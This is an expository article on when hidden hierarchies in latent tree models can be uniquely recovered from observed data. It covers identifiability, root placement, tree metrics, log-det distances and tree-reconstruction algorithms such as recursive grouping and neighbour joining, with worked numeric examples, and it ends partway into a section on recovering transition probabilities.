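# When a Hidden Hierarchy Can Be Uniquely Recovered from Observations

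## What it means to recover a hidden hierarchy

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody has observed and that researchers infer from quantities they did observe. *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications* (Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues, 2014) gives personality in psychology and social class in economics as examples. Many models arrange latent variables in a hierarchy. Biologists put extinct ancestors above living species, linguists put phrases above words, and programs that sort documents put broad topics above narrow ones. The data cover only the bottom level, and the levels above it are hypotheses about what produced the patterns in the data.

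Sometimes exactly one hierarchy fits the observed bottom level, apart from trivial changes such as renaming. When several quite different hierarchies fit equally well, more data of the same kind will never distinguish between them. Biologists encountered this problem early, in phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees from living species. Statisticians and machine learning researchers took it up later. AI safety researchers now study a version called ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to the things that human concepts refer to.

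### The latent tree model

The oldest and best-established results concern hierarchies shaped like trees. A tree is a graph in which exactly one path joins any two nodes, and its leaves are the nodes with a single neighbour. In a latent tree model, the leaves represent observed variables, the inner nodes represent latent variables, and each edge represents a direct dependence between the two variables it joins.

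In *Latent Tree Analysis*, Zhang and Poon (2016) show a small hidden hierarchy learned from text. Each leaf indicates whether a particular word occurs in a document. The leaves for "card", "video" and "driver" share a parent, a latent variable with two states. The word "card" appears with probability 0.47 in one state, which covers 12% of the documents, and with probability 0.01 in the other. A second latent variable is the parent of "windows" and "dos". Both latent variables share a higher-level parent, which Zhang and Poon interpret as a general topic about computers.

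To write such a model down, pick an inner node as the root *r* and point every edge away from it. If *y* is a full assignment of values to all the nodes, hidden ones included, its probability is

$$p(y) = p(y_r)\prod_{u \to v} p(y_v \mid y_u).$$

One can generate data from the tree by drawing a value for the root, then a value for each of its children given the root alone, and so on down to the leaves. The probability of all these values together is the product of the probabilities of the individual draws. Because the inner nodes are hidden, one sums this product over all their possible values to get the observed distribution, which is the joint distribution of the leaves that one would know with unlimited data. *Latent tree models* (Zwiernik, 2017) defines the model for a given tree as the set of all leaf distributions that arise in this way.

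When the variables have finitely many states, the probabilities on an edge form a table called a transition matrix, with one row for each state of the parent. Each row sums to one. If every node has the same number of states and the matrices are otherwise unrestricted, the model is the general Markov model. For DNA, the states are the letters A, C, G and T. *Identifiability of Large Phylogenetic Mixtures for Many Phylogenetic Model Structures* (Kagy and Sullivant, 2025) gives an example matrix in which a C in the ancestor has a 40% chance of becoming a G in the descendant. Biologists often restrict the matrices much further. The Jukes–Cantor model, for instance, makes every change of letter along an edge equally likely.

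### Shape, probabilities, hidden values

Zwiernik distinguishes three tasks that "recovering the hierarchy" can mean. The first is to find the topology, which is the branching shape of the tree with its leaves labelled. The second is to find the probabilities, meaning the root distribution and the transition matrices, when the topology is already known. The third is to use the complete model to infer the hidden values behind a single observation, such as the letter an extinct ancestor carried at one position in its DNA.

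Hidden values usually stay uncertain even when the model is fully known. Bayes' rule gives only a probability for each hidden state. In Zhang and Poon's example, a document containing "card" belongs to the video-card topic with probability 0.12 × 0.47 / (0.12 × 0.47 + 0.88 × 0.01), or about 87%. If "video" occurs too, the probability rises to 99%. A document with none of the three words still has a 4% chance of belonging to the topic, judging by those words alone, and reading a million other documents would not settle whether it does. Theorems about unique recovery therefore mostly concern topologies and probabilities.

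### Identifiability, data and computing time

Unique recovery is called identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* that studying it starts with assuming the observed distribution is known exactly. A feature of a model, such as its topology, is identifiable if the observed distribution determines it, given the model class, up to a stated set of harmless changes such as renaming. Identifiability therefore depends on both the model class and the changes allowed, but mostly on the model class.

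Requiring unique recovery for every possible parameter value is usually too strict. If two states of a hidden variable have identical effects on everything observed, the observations depend only on the states' combined probability and can't show how it is divided between them. Such coincidences are exceptional, so theorists settle for generic identifiability, which allows failures on a set of parameter values of measure zero, just as a line drawn across a square has zero area. Allman and colleagues point out that scientists had for decades fitted mixtures of yes-or-no variables, for example to classify bacteria, although these models were known to fail the strict definition. They then proved that the models are generically identifiable with enough observed variables, which explains why they had worked well in practice.

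Definitions vary a little. Zwiernik requires only that, outside the exceptional set, finitely many parameter settings fit. Allman and colleagues consider this potentially too weak, because those settings might differ by more than renaming.

Counting unknowns is not enough to establish that a model is identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, with four observed yes-or-no variables and a hidden variable with three states. The model has 14 free parameters, and the distributions of four yes-or-no variables form a 15-dimensional space, so a unique answer seems possible. But the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so typically infinitely many parameter settings produce the same distribution.

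Identifiability also does not guarantee that a sample is large enough or that a fast algorithm exists. A real sample gives only an estimate of the observed distribution, and sample complexity is the number of observations needed to recover the hierarchy from such an estimate. Mossel and Roch (2006) distinguish these requirements in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models*. Maximum likelihood, which picks the tree and probabilities that make the data most probable, converges to the true tree and probabilities as data accumulate, but computing it is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do it quickly in every case.

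Mossel and Roch's other example is a problem called learning parity with noise. The task is to find a secret subset of positions in a string of bits. Each sample consists of a random string and a label, sometimes wrong, for whether the string has an odd number of ones in those positions. After a modest number of samples, only one subset fits well, but computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method finds it. The problem can be written as a chain-shaped latent tree with four states per node. If the conjecture holds, then for some latent trees the data contain enough information to identify the answer, but no efficient method can find it.

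### Three leaves are enough and two are too few

The smallest interesting case has one hidden variable *H* and three leaves. Let all four be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correlations of the leaves with *H* be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Each leaf is then its correlation times *H*, plus noise of its own. The noises are independent of one another, so whatever two leaves share comes through *H*, and the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with *H*. An observer sees

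- 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between leaves 1 and 2,
- 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 between leaves 1 and 3,
- 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between leaves 2 and 3.

We can work backwards from the observed correlations by multiplying the two that involve leaf 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. The contributions of leaves 2 and 3 cancel, leaving the square of leaf 1's correlation with *H*, so that correlation is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the other two are 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. Choosing −0.8 instead flips all three signs, which is equivalent to reversing the scale of *H*.

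Without leaf 3, the only evidence left is the observed correlation of 0.48, which fits any two hidden correlations whose product is 0.48. They could be 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.96 and 0.5, or 0.48 and 1. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, give the solution in which both equal the square root of the observed correlation, here about 0.69. The data give no reason to prefer this solution to the others. Similarly, for discrete variables, Allman and colleagues report that two-way tables have no unique decomposition into hidden classes, whereas three-way tables do under suitable conditions.

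The three-leaf example also has an exceptional set, which Zwiernik works out. If leaf 1 has correlation 0 with *H*, its observed correlations with leaves 2 and 3 are also 0, and the formula for leaf 2 or leaf 3 divides zero by zero. For those two leaves, the observations give only the product of their correlations with *H*, as in the two-leaf problem. In the cube of all possible triples of hidden correlations, the exceptional triples lie on three planes, which have no volume.

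In practice, though, values close to a slice are nearly as bad as values on it. If the first hidden correlation is 0.05 instead of 0.8, the observed correlations are 0.03, 0.025 and 0.30. With a thousand observations, each has a typical sampling error of about 0.03, so the estimated ratio of the first two, which the calculation for leaves 2 and 3 requires, could take almost any value. This makes the estimate useless even though the model is identifiable at this point.

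### What no data can fix

Some ambiguities remain even in the best case. The mildest is in the names of the hidden states. The observed distribution is a sum over those states, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A hidden variable with *r* states therefore has *r*! equivalent labellings, which statisticians call label swapping. Each hidden variable can be relabelled separately, so the number of labellings grows quickly with the number of variables. A DNA tree with three hidden ancestors has 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 parameter settings that differ only in what each ancestor's letters are called. This rarely matters, but the model alone doesn't determine which hidden state should be called "A".

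The position of the root is a more serious loss. Take two neighbouring hidden nodes *a* and *b*, with the root at *a*. The formula contains the factors p(a) p(b | a). By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(a,b) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b),$$

so one can move the root to *b*, turn the arrow round and leave the distribution exactly as it was. Repeating the step takes the root anywhere in the tree. Zhang and Poon conclude that no data can reveal the directions of the edges in a latent tree model.

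One could redraw the topic tree with the "windows" and "dos" variable at the top and the general computer topic beneath it, and the fit would be identical. Mourad and colleagues mention that researchers stopped using the name "hierarchical latent class models" because such a model does not inherently reveal a hierarchy. The splits, however, are the same wherever the root goes. Each split is the division of the leaves into two groups that results from cutting an edge, for example "card", "video" and "driver" against all the rest. Deciding which side of a split is more general takes outside information or a further assumption.

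Biologists need to locate the root of a tree to know which way time runs along its edges. *Assessing Confidence in Root Placement on Phylogenies* (Naser-Khdour, Minh and Lanfear, 2021) describes the usual methods. One is to add an outgroup, a species already believed to lie outside the group under study, and place the root where it attaches. Another is to assume a molecular clock, so that mutations accumulate at the same rate in every lineage. A third is to assume a nonreversible process of mutation, which looks statistically different when run backwards. If all the edges must share one such process, reversing an edge generally produces probabilities that the model doesn't allow, so the data can help locate the root. Edge direction is a similar problem in trees without hidden nodes. *Structure Learning for Directed Trees with Zero-Inflated Compositional Nodes* (2026) solves it with a scoring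 rule under which a child depends on its parent in a way that a reversed edge can't reproduce.

Hidden nodes with only two neighbours are the remaining problem. Suppose *h* sits between *a* and *b*. The probability of *b* given *a* is the sum over all values of *h* of p(h | a) p(b | h), which is the rule for multiplying two transition matrices. The product is itself a transition matrix, so a single edge from *a* to *b* can give the same probabilities. *On Tree-Network Distinguishability and Full Identifiability of Phylogenetic Networks* (2026) states the condition for restricted models, which is that the class must contain the products of its own matrices. Conversely, one can insert any number of hidden nodes on an edge. With Gaussian variables, an edge of correlation 0.64 could equally be two edges of correlation 0.8 each.

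A hidden node with only one neighbour disappears even more easily, because its row of probabilities sums to one and drops out. In evolutionary terms, an ancestor can be detected separately only if at least two of the lineages branching from it have survivors. The oldest split in the tree is visible only as a point somewhere along an edge.

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, exclude these phantoms with two conditions that go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Every hidden variable must have at least three neighbours. And no two neighbours may be perfectly dependent, in which case one could merge them, or independent, in which case one could cut the edge. When all the variables also have the same number of states, the tree that remains is unique up to renaming. (Finding it takes comparisons among four leaves at a time, since any three leaves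 hang together in only one way.)

### One hidden variable that fits everything

Without the condition about equal numbers of states, uniqueness fails. Suppes and Zanotti proved that for any joint distribution of two-valued variables, there is a single hidden variable that makes them all independent of one another once its state is known. Their proof gives the hidden variable one state for each possible joint outcome, so the construction uses 2<sup>m</sup> states for *m* observed variables. Knowing the state then fixes the value of every observed variable, which makes them trivially independent. Suppes and Zanotti acknowledged that "the artificial character" of this hidden variable severely limits its scientific interest.

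A hidden variable with 2<sup>m−1</sup> states, half the number of possible observations, can produce any distribution over *m* binary variables. Its state can record all the observed variables except the last, which then varies at random with a probability that depends on the state. *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces* (Montúfar, 2010) shows that no smaller number of states works for every distribution. For example, suppose the observations are strings of *m* bits with an even number of ones, all equally likely. Any two different strings in this set differ in at least two places. Each hidden state sets the bits independently, so a state that could produce both strings could also produce one that takes a single differing bit from the second string and everything else from the first. That string would have an odd number of ones, which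 never happens. Each of the 2<sup>m−1</sup> strings therefore needs its own hidden state.

Approximating this distribution hardly reduces the number of states needed. *Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation* (2026) proves that coming within a distance ε of it, for any ε below one third, takes more than (1 − 3ε) 2<sup>m−1</sup> states. Distance here means the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For 20 bits and ε = 0.1, more than 367,000 states are needed.

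Whether a single hidden variable can account for a distribution depends on how many states it is allowed. Suppose three variables are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, with correlations 0.48, 0.40 and 0.10. A test that Suppes and Zanotti give in the same article shows that such a joint distribution exists. The product rule from the Gaussian case also holds for two-state variables, so if the hidden variable had two states, the square of the first variable's correlation with it would be 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 1.92. This is impossible because no correlation exceeds 1, but a hidden variable with four states reproduces the distribution exactly.

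The same goes for whole hierarchies. Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables came from a branching tree with 18 two-state ancestors. A flat model, with one hidden variable of 524,288 states and no levels, fits their observed distribution exactly as well. Only a restriction on the model class rules it out. The general Markov model restricts the class by giving every node the same number of states, *d*. Zwiernik gives a bound showing that a hidden variable with three *d*-state leaves can reproduce any distribution of them once it has *d*<sup>2</sup> states. The general Markov model allows it only *d*. This restriction is still an assumption that the observed distribution can't confirm. Allman and colleagues likewise assume that the number of hidden classes is known.

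Dropping such restrictions may do less harm than the exact theory suggests, at least for flat models. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies *p* yes-or-no responses, such as answers to test questions, whose probabilities depend on hidden traits through a curve of known shape. The distribution of the traits in the population is unrestricted. Exact identifiability then fails for almost every parameter value, because a change in the trait distribution can offset any sufficiently small change in the parameters and leave the observed distribution the same. Fixing the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments of the traits doesn't restore identifiability.

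Yet Cui and Xu also prove, under regularity conditions, that the parameter settings that fit equally well are close together. The gap between them is at most C exp(−c (log p)<sup>2</sup>) for some positive constants *C* and *c*, which shrinks faster than any power of 1/*p* as questions are added. The restriction here is the known response curve, which prevents the hidden variable from encoding every pattern of answers, as Suppes and Zanotti's hidden variable does.

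## Recovering the shape of a tree from pairwise dependence

Three leaves can be joined into a tree in only one way, but four can be joined in three ways. An inner edge can separate leaves 1 and 2 from leaves 3 and 4, which biologists write as 12|34, or it can split the leaves as 13|24 or 14|23. Each of these four-leaf trees is called a quartet. For Gaussian and two-state variables, the correlations between pairs of leaves are enough to identify the quartet that produced them, and the quartets together determine a tree of any size.

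### Correlations multiply along a path

The product rule for two leaves with a shared hidden parent also holds for longer paths. Take three variables *a*, *h* and *b*, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *h* lie between the other two, so that *a* and *b* are independent once *h* is known. Suppose also that the average of *a* for a given value of *h* is ρ<sub>ah</sub>*h*, and the average of *b* is ρ<sub>hb</sub>*h*. Then

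$$\rho_{ab} = E[ab] = E\big[E[a \mid h]\,E[b \mid h]\big] = \rho_{ah}\,\rho_{hb}\,E[h^2] = \rho_{ah}\,\rho_{hb}.$$

If more hidden nodes lie between *h* and *b*, one splits ρ<sub>hb</sub> in the same way, and continues until only single edges remain. The correlation between any two nodes *i* and *j* is therefore the product of the correlations on the edges between them:

$$\rho_{ij} = \prod_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{path}(i,j)} \rho_{uv}.$$

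Apart from the tree itself, the derivation assumes only that the average of each variable, given a neighbour's value, is a straight-line function of that value. Gaussian variables satisfy this. So do two-state variables, because a straight line passes through any two points. *Testing properties of trees in graphical models with covariance queries* (Burova, Calvillo and colleagues, 2026) adds linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a multiple of its parent plus independent noise.

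With three states, the rule can fail badly. Let *h* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let both leaves equal *h*<sup>2</sup>. Each leaf has correlation 0 with *h*, so the rule gives a correlation of 0 between the leaves, but their actual correlation is 1.

### A quartet worked through

Suppose the true tree is 12|34, each of the four outer edges has correlation 0.8, and the inner edge has correlation 0.5. Leaves 1 and 2 are two outer edges apart, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and leaves 3 and 4 have the same correlation. Any other pair is also separated by the inner edge, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. An observer who doesn't know the tree can multiply the correlations for each way of pairing up the leaves:

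| Pairing | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 34 | 0.64 × 0.64 | 0.4096 |
| 13 and 24 | 0.32 × 0.32 | 0.1024 |
| 14 and 23 | 0.32 × 0.32 | 0.1024 |

Every outer edge contributes once to each product. The inner edge contributes nothing to the top row and twice to each of the others, so

$$\rho_{13}\,\rho_{24} = \rho_{14}\,\rho_{23} = \rho_{12}\,\rho_{34}\,\rho_{\text{inner}}^2.$$

The largest product in absolute value therefore identifies the split, here 12|34. The ratio 0.1024 / 0.4096 = 0.25 is the square of the inner correlation, so that correlation is 0.5 or −0.5. The three-leaf formula still works for an outer edge. For leaf 1, it gives 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.64, the square of the leaf's correlation with its parent. If all three products had been equal, the inner correlation would have been 1 or −1, and merging the two hidden nodes would have left a star with four leaves.

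Pairing the leaves that correlate most strongly can give the wrong tree. For example, with the same topology 12|34, suppose leaves 1 and 3 have edges of 0.9, leaves 2 and 4 have edges of 0.4, and the inner edge is 0.8. Leaves 1 and 3 then have a correlation of 0.65, while the siblings 1 and 2 have only 0.36. The product of correlations is still largest for the correct pairing, at 0.130 for 12|34 against 0.083 for each of the other two.

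The model is also testable because the two smaller products must be equal. If all three products differ, the correlations can't come from a Gaussian quartet.

### From products to distances

Logarithms turn the products of correlations into sums of distances. If the distance between two variables is defined as d = −log |ρ|, a strong correlation means a short distance, and the distance between two leaves is the sum of the lengths of the edges on the path between them. A table of distances with this property is a tree metric. In the first quartet, using natural logarithms, each outer edge has length 0.22 and the inner edge has length 0.69. The sum of distances is 0.89 for the pairing 12 and 34, and 2.28 for each of the other two pairings. The smallest sum gives the split, and half the difference between the two values, 0.69, is the length of the inner edge.

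A table of distances satisfies the four-point condition if, for any four leaves, the two largest of these three sums are equal. In symbols,

$$d(i,j) + d(k,l) \le \max\{\,d(i,k) + d(j,l),\; d(i,l) + d(j,k)\,\}$$

for every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*, including choices that repeat a leaf. A theorem from phylogenetics states that a nonnegative table of distances is a tree metric exactly when it meets this condition, and that the tree and its edge lengths are then unique.

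*Tree metrics* (Roch, 2012) proves uniqueness with the same arithmetic as in the quartet. The distances determine how each set of four leaves splits, and these splits determine the whole topology. To find the length of an inner edge, one picks leaves *a* and *b* on one side, whose connecting path passes through one end of the edge, and leaves *u* and *v* on the other side, whose connecting path passes through the other end. The length is ½(d(a,u) + d(b,v) − d(a,b) − d(u,v)). For the edge at a leaf *x*, one picks leaves *y* and *z* such that the path between them passes through the edge's other end. The length is ½(d(x,y) + d(x,z) − d(y,z)).

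Roch's *Tree-metric theorem* (2012) proves the converse, that every table meeting the four-point condition comes from some tree, by constructing the tree. The procedure chooses a leaf *r* and computes, for each pair of other leaves, the length their paths from *r* share. It joins the pair with the longest shared path, treats it as a single leaf, and repeats. The four-point condition guarantees that these shared lengths are consistent, so the procedure never produces an edge of negative length.

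Four towns on a ring road, with neighbouring towns 1 apart and opposite towns 2 apart, fail the condition. The sums are 2, 2 and 4, and because the two largest differ, no tree produces these distances. Four variables all at distance 2 from one another satisfy the condition, but no tree made of those four alone has these distances. The tree that does has a hidden node in the middle, at distance 1 from each variable. Here the pairwise distances determine both that a hidden variable exists and where it attaches.

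For Gaussian variables, it follows that if none of the correlations between leaves is zero, they determine the topology and the correlation on every edge, up to sign, as Zwiernik states. In *Learning Hidden Causes from Empirical Data*, Pearl proved that the dependence between pairs of leaves also determines the topology of a tree of two-state variables, and showed how to reconstruct the tree in time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* leaves. These theorems assume that every hidden node has at least three neighbours, and they do not determine the location of the root.

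### Variables with more than two states

DNA has four states and proteins have twenty amino acids, so biologists needed a distance that doesn't rely on correlation. Let *P*<sup>ab</sup> be the matrix with a row for each state of leaf *a*, giving the probabilities of the states of leaf *b*. This matrix is the product of the transition matrices along the path from *a* to *b*. The determinant, a single number that one can compute from any square matrix, has the convenient property that the determinant of a product equals the product of the determinants. Determinants therefore multiply along paths just as correlations do. Since the value can depend on the direction of travel, one uses both directions:

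$$d(a,b) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(\det P^{ab}\,\det P^{ba}\big).$$

This is the log-det distance. With two states it equals −log |ρ|, the distance used above.

Under the Jukes–Cantor model, the log-det distance is −3 log(1 − 4θ), where θ is the probability of each particular change of letter. If θ = 0.05, 15% of the letters change along an edge, and the edge has length 0.67. After two such edges, 27% of the letters differ from those at the start, not 30%, because some letters change twice and a few of these change back. The share of differing letters therefore doesn't add up along a path. The log-det distance does, since a 27% difference means θ = 0.09 and a distance of 1.34, which is twice 0.67. Roch (2012), in *Markov Models on Trees*, shows that the log-det distance is elapsed time, in suitable units, when one time-reversible process with fixed rates runs along the whole tree.

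The edges need not share a common process, however. Steel (1994), in *Recovering a Tree from the Leaf Colourations It Generates*, used the general Markov model, in which each edge can have its own transition matrix. He proved that the pairwise tables for the leaves determine the unrooted topology if every state has positive probability at the root and no transition matrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. An algorithm can find the topology in polynomial time. Kaehler (2016), in *Full Reconstruction of Non-Stationary Strand-Symmetric Models on Rooted Phylogenies*, quotes a later version by Joseph Chang, which requires that every transition matrix be invertible and do more than rename the states. The two conditions on the matrices are equivalent, because a transition matrix has determinant 1 or −1 only if it renames the states.

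Steel's own distance is slightly simpler. He takes −log |det *F*<sub>ij</sub>|, where *F*<sub>ij</sub> is the joint table of leaves *i* and *j*, holding the probability of each pair of states. It differs from the log-det distance only by an amount for each leaf, which depends on how common the states are there. Each leaf appears once in each of the three sums for a quartet, so these amounts cancel in every comparison. (Independent measurement noise at a single leaf cancels in the same way.) One can even skip the logarithm. Steel proves that the path from leaf 1 to leaf 2 avoids the path from 3 to 4 exactly when

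$$\det F_{13}\,\det F_{24} = \det F_{14}\,\det F_{23}.$$

*Species tree inference from genomic sequences using the log-det distance* (2018) uses the same additivity to identify the tree of species from genomic data, and *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (2025) uses it to recover a hierarchy from medical records. Pairwise tables generally don't determine the transition matrices, so recovering the matrices requires joint tables of three leaves at a time.

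### What happens when a condition fails

Roch gives two-state examples in which the determinant takes a forbidden value on every edge. If the determinant is 0, both rows of the transition matrix are the same, so a child's state doesn't depend on its parent's. All the leaves are then independent, and the trees 12|34 and 13|24 give the same distribution. If every matrix is the identity, with determinant 1, all the leaves are always equal, and the two trees again give the same distribution.

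A single edge with correlation 0 leaves less ambiguity. Zwiernik considers a Gaussian quartet 12|34 in which only the inner edge has correlation 0. Leaves 1 and 2 are then uncorrelated with 3 and 4, and this pattern of zeros still identifies the split. However, the correlations on the outer edges can be recovered only as the products ρ<sub>12</sub> and ρ<sub>34</sub>. If the edge at leaf 1 has correlation 0 instead, that leaf is independent of the others and could attach anywhere.

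Steel's condition on the root matters too. Suppose leaf 1 branches off directly at the root, and the root is always in the same state. Leaf 1 is again independent of the other leaves, even if every transition matrix meets the determinant condition. Only one unrooted tree can join the other three leaves, so all three possible quartet trees can give the same distribution.

With three or more states, a determinant of 0 doesn't imply independence. Zwiernik's example is a three-state matrix whose first two rows are equal but whose third is different, such as

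$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The child is in state 3 with probability 0.8 if its parent is, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The two variables are dependent, but the transition matrix has two equal rows, so its determinant is 0. If every edge of a quartet has this matrix, all the log-det distances between leaves are infinite, so the method can't distinguish one tree from another.

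The pairwise tables still contain enough information to recover the tree, though. Merging states 1 and 2 gives each edge a two-state matrix that keeps the parent's state with probability 0.8. If the two resulting states are equally common at the root, each edge has a correlation of 0.6. Siblings then have a correlation of 0.36 and other pairs 0.216, so the ordinary product test finds the split. A nonzero determinant is therefore sufficient for recovering the tree but not always necessary.

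The remaining condition is that all variables have the same number of states. Without it, a star whose centre has eight states can reproduce the joint distribution of any four two-state variables, even when the product test clearly gives the split 12|34.

Values close to the forbidden ones make the tree harder to recover from finite data. When the inner edge of a quartet has a determinant near 1, the three sums are almost equal, and sampling error can easily change which is smallest. Mossel and Roch therefore accept, in the first stage of their method, a tree in which some such edges have shrunk to a point.

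### Rebuilding the tree by grouping siblings

One can in principle assemble the tree from the splits for every four leaves, but with estimated distances these splits often contradict one another. Choi and colleagues note that finding the tree that agrees with the most splits is NP-hard. Their recursive grouping algorithm instead works upwards from the leaves, finding siblings and giving them a parent.

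For variables *i* and *j*, the algorithm computes the difference d(i,k) − d(j,k) for every other variable *k*. If *i* and *j* are leaves with the same parent, their paths to any *k* are identical from that parent onwards, so the difference is the same for every *k*. If *i* is a leaf and *j* is its parent, every path from *i* runs through *j*, so the difference always equals d(i,j). If the difference varies with *k*, the algorithm sets the pair aside for now.

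Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of six observed variables and three hidden ones. Observed variable 2 is an inner node with its own leaf, variable 4. An observed inner node is equivalent to a leaf on an edge of length 0. Giving their tree some edge lengths produces the following distances, in units of 0.1, where 1 unit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
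|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **2** | | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **3** | | | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| **4** | | | | 9 | 10 |
| **5** | | | | | 3 |

1. Compare variables 5 and 6. Their distances to variable 1 are 7 and 8, to variable 2 they are 6 and 7, to variable 3 they are 5 and 6, and to variable 4 they are 9 and 10. The difference is always −1, so 5 and 6 are siblings.

2. Compare 4 and 2. The difference is always 3, which is also the distance between them, so 4 is a leaf and 2 is its parent. For 1 and 2 the difference is 3 when *k* is 4 and 1 otherwise, so the algorithm doesn't group them yet. No other pair passes the test.

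3. Add a hidden parent *h*<sub>1</sub> above 5 and 6. The edges to its children must add up to 3 and differ by 1, so 5 is at distance ½(3 − 1) = 1 and 6 at distance 2. Subtracting 1 from the distances of variable 5 puts *h*<sub>1</sub> at distance 6 from variable 1, at 5 from variable 2 and at 4 from variable 3.

4. Set aside 4, 5 and 6, whose parents are now known, and repeat the test on 1, 2, 3 and *h*<sub>1</sub>. The difference for 1 and 2 is now always 1, and for 3 and *h*<sub>1</sub> it is always 2. Both pairs are siblings, so each gets a hidden parent, *h*<sub>2</sub> for the pair 1 and 2 and *h*<sub>3</sub> for the pair 3 and *h*<sub>1</sub>.

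5. Only *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> remain, so join them. Variables 1 and 3 are 8 apart, with edges of 2 and 3 to their parents, which leaves 3 for the edge between *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>.

Choi and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers every tree that has no redundant hidden nodes if the distances are exact. Its running time is at most proportional to the length of the longest path in the tree times the cube of the number of observed variables.

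In a real sample the differences are never exactly constant, so the practical version treats a pair as siblings if the differences vary by less than a chosen threshold. It ignores long distances, because samples give poor estimates of weak correlations, and it averages several estimates when it places a new hidden node. Choi and colleagues found the threshold hard to choose with limited data, and in their experiments they replaced it with a clustering method.

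### Neighbour joining and other shortcuts

Neighbour joining, the most popular distance method in phylogenetics, merges one pair at a time. Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter, in *Why neighbor-joining works*, describe the rule. Among *n* leaves, it selects the pair with the smallest value of

$$Q(i,j) = d(i,j) - \frac{1}{n-2}\Big(\sum_{k \ne i} d(i,k) + \sum_{k \ne j} d(j,k)\Big).$$

The subtraction corrects for leaves that are far from all the others because their own edges are long. In the lopsided quartet, where leaves 1 and 3 had the strongest correlation, *Q* is −2.49 for the true sibling pairs 12 and 34 and −2.27 for every other pair. The algorithm replaces the chosen pair with a single node, whose distance to each remaining node is the average of the pair's distances to it. It repeats this until three nodes are left. The algorithm always returns a tree, even when no tree fits the distances.

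Mihaescu and colleagues cite a theorem by Kevin Atteson that neighbour joining finds the correct topology if every estimated distance differs from its true value by less than half the length of the shortest edge. In practice the method often succeeds when the errors are larger. With four leaves it makes the same choice as the four-point sums, but with more leaves the two can disagree. In one five-leaf example, Mihaescu and colleagues change a single distance from 6 to 3. The four-point sums then give the wrong tree for one quartet, but neighbour joining still finds the right tree for all five leaves. In an eight-leaf example, the sums are right for every quartet, but neighbour joining fails. They prove that neighbour joining can't fail this way with seven leaves or fewer, and that an extra condition on the quartets rules out such failures in larger trees.

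*Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models* (Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues, 2020) replaces *Q* with a test on whole groups of leaves. If a single edge separates a group from the rest of the tree, every path out of the group crosses that edge, so the table of similarities between members and non-members has rank one (its rows are multiples of one another). In the first quartet, both rows of the table between leaves 1, 2 and leaves 3, 4 are (0.32, 0.32). Between leaves 1, 3 and leaves 2, 4, the rows are (0.64, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.64), so 1 and 3 don't form such a group. In a simulation with 512 leaves and 500 observations, the test separated siblings from other pairs perfectly, while the *Q* values of siblings and other pairs overlapped considerably.

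Choi and colleagues also speed up recursive grouping by first building the Chow–Liu tree, the best-fitting tree that joins the observed variables directly, without hidden ones. For Gaussian variables, it is the tree with the smallest total distance. In the six-variable example, its edges are 1–2, 2–4, 2–5, 3–5 and 5–6. Neighbours in this tree are likely to be close in the true tree, so the algorithm runs recursive grouping only on small neighbourhoods. It first groups 2 with its neighbours 1, 4 and 5, which reveals *h*<sub>2</sub>. It then groups 5 with its current neighbours 3, 6 and *h*<sub>2</sub>, which reveals the other two hidden nodes. The result is the same tree, and no step involves more than four variables.

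All of these methods start from the distances between every pair of variables, or about 500 billion distances for a million variables. Burova and colleagues report that earlier methods need far fewer if one can choose which pairs to measure. About *n* times a power of log *n* exact distances are enough to reconstruct a tree of *n* variables whose nodes have a bounded number of neighbours. Every node can be measured in that setting, but a random sample of the nodes behaves like the observed part of a latent tree. Burova and colleagues use such samples to answer narrower questions without reconstructing the tree. For example, they can test whether the longest path includes at least a tenth of all the nodes with a number of distances that grows only as a power of log *n*.

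## Recovering the hidden states and transition probabilities

The topology of a latent tree shows which leaves a hidden variable connects, but not how common the variable's states are or how each state affects the leaves. Suppose three medical tests depend on an illness that doctors can't observe directly, and the results are independent given the illness. Three leaves have only one possible topology, so the tree's shape is known. Here are two different accounts of the illness, with the probability of a positive result on each test.

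| | Share of patients | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Account A**, ill | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Account A**, healthy | 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Account B**, ill | 36% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| **Account B**, healthy | 64% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

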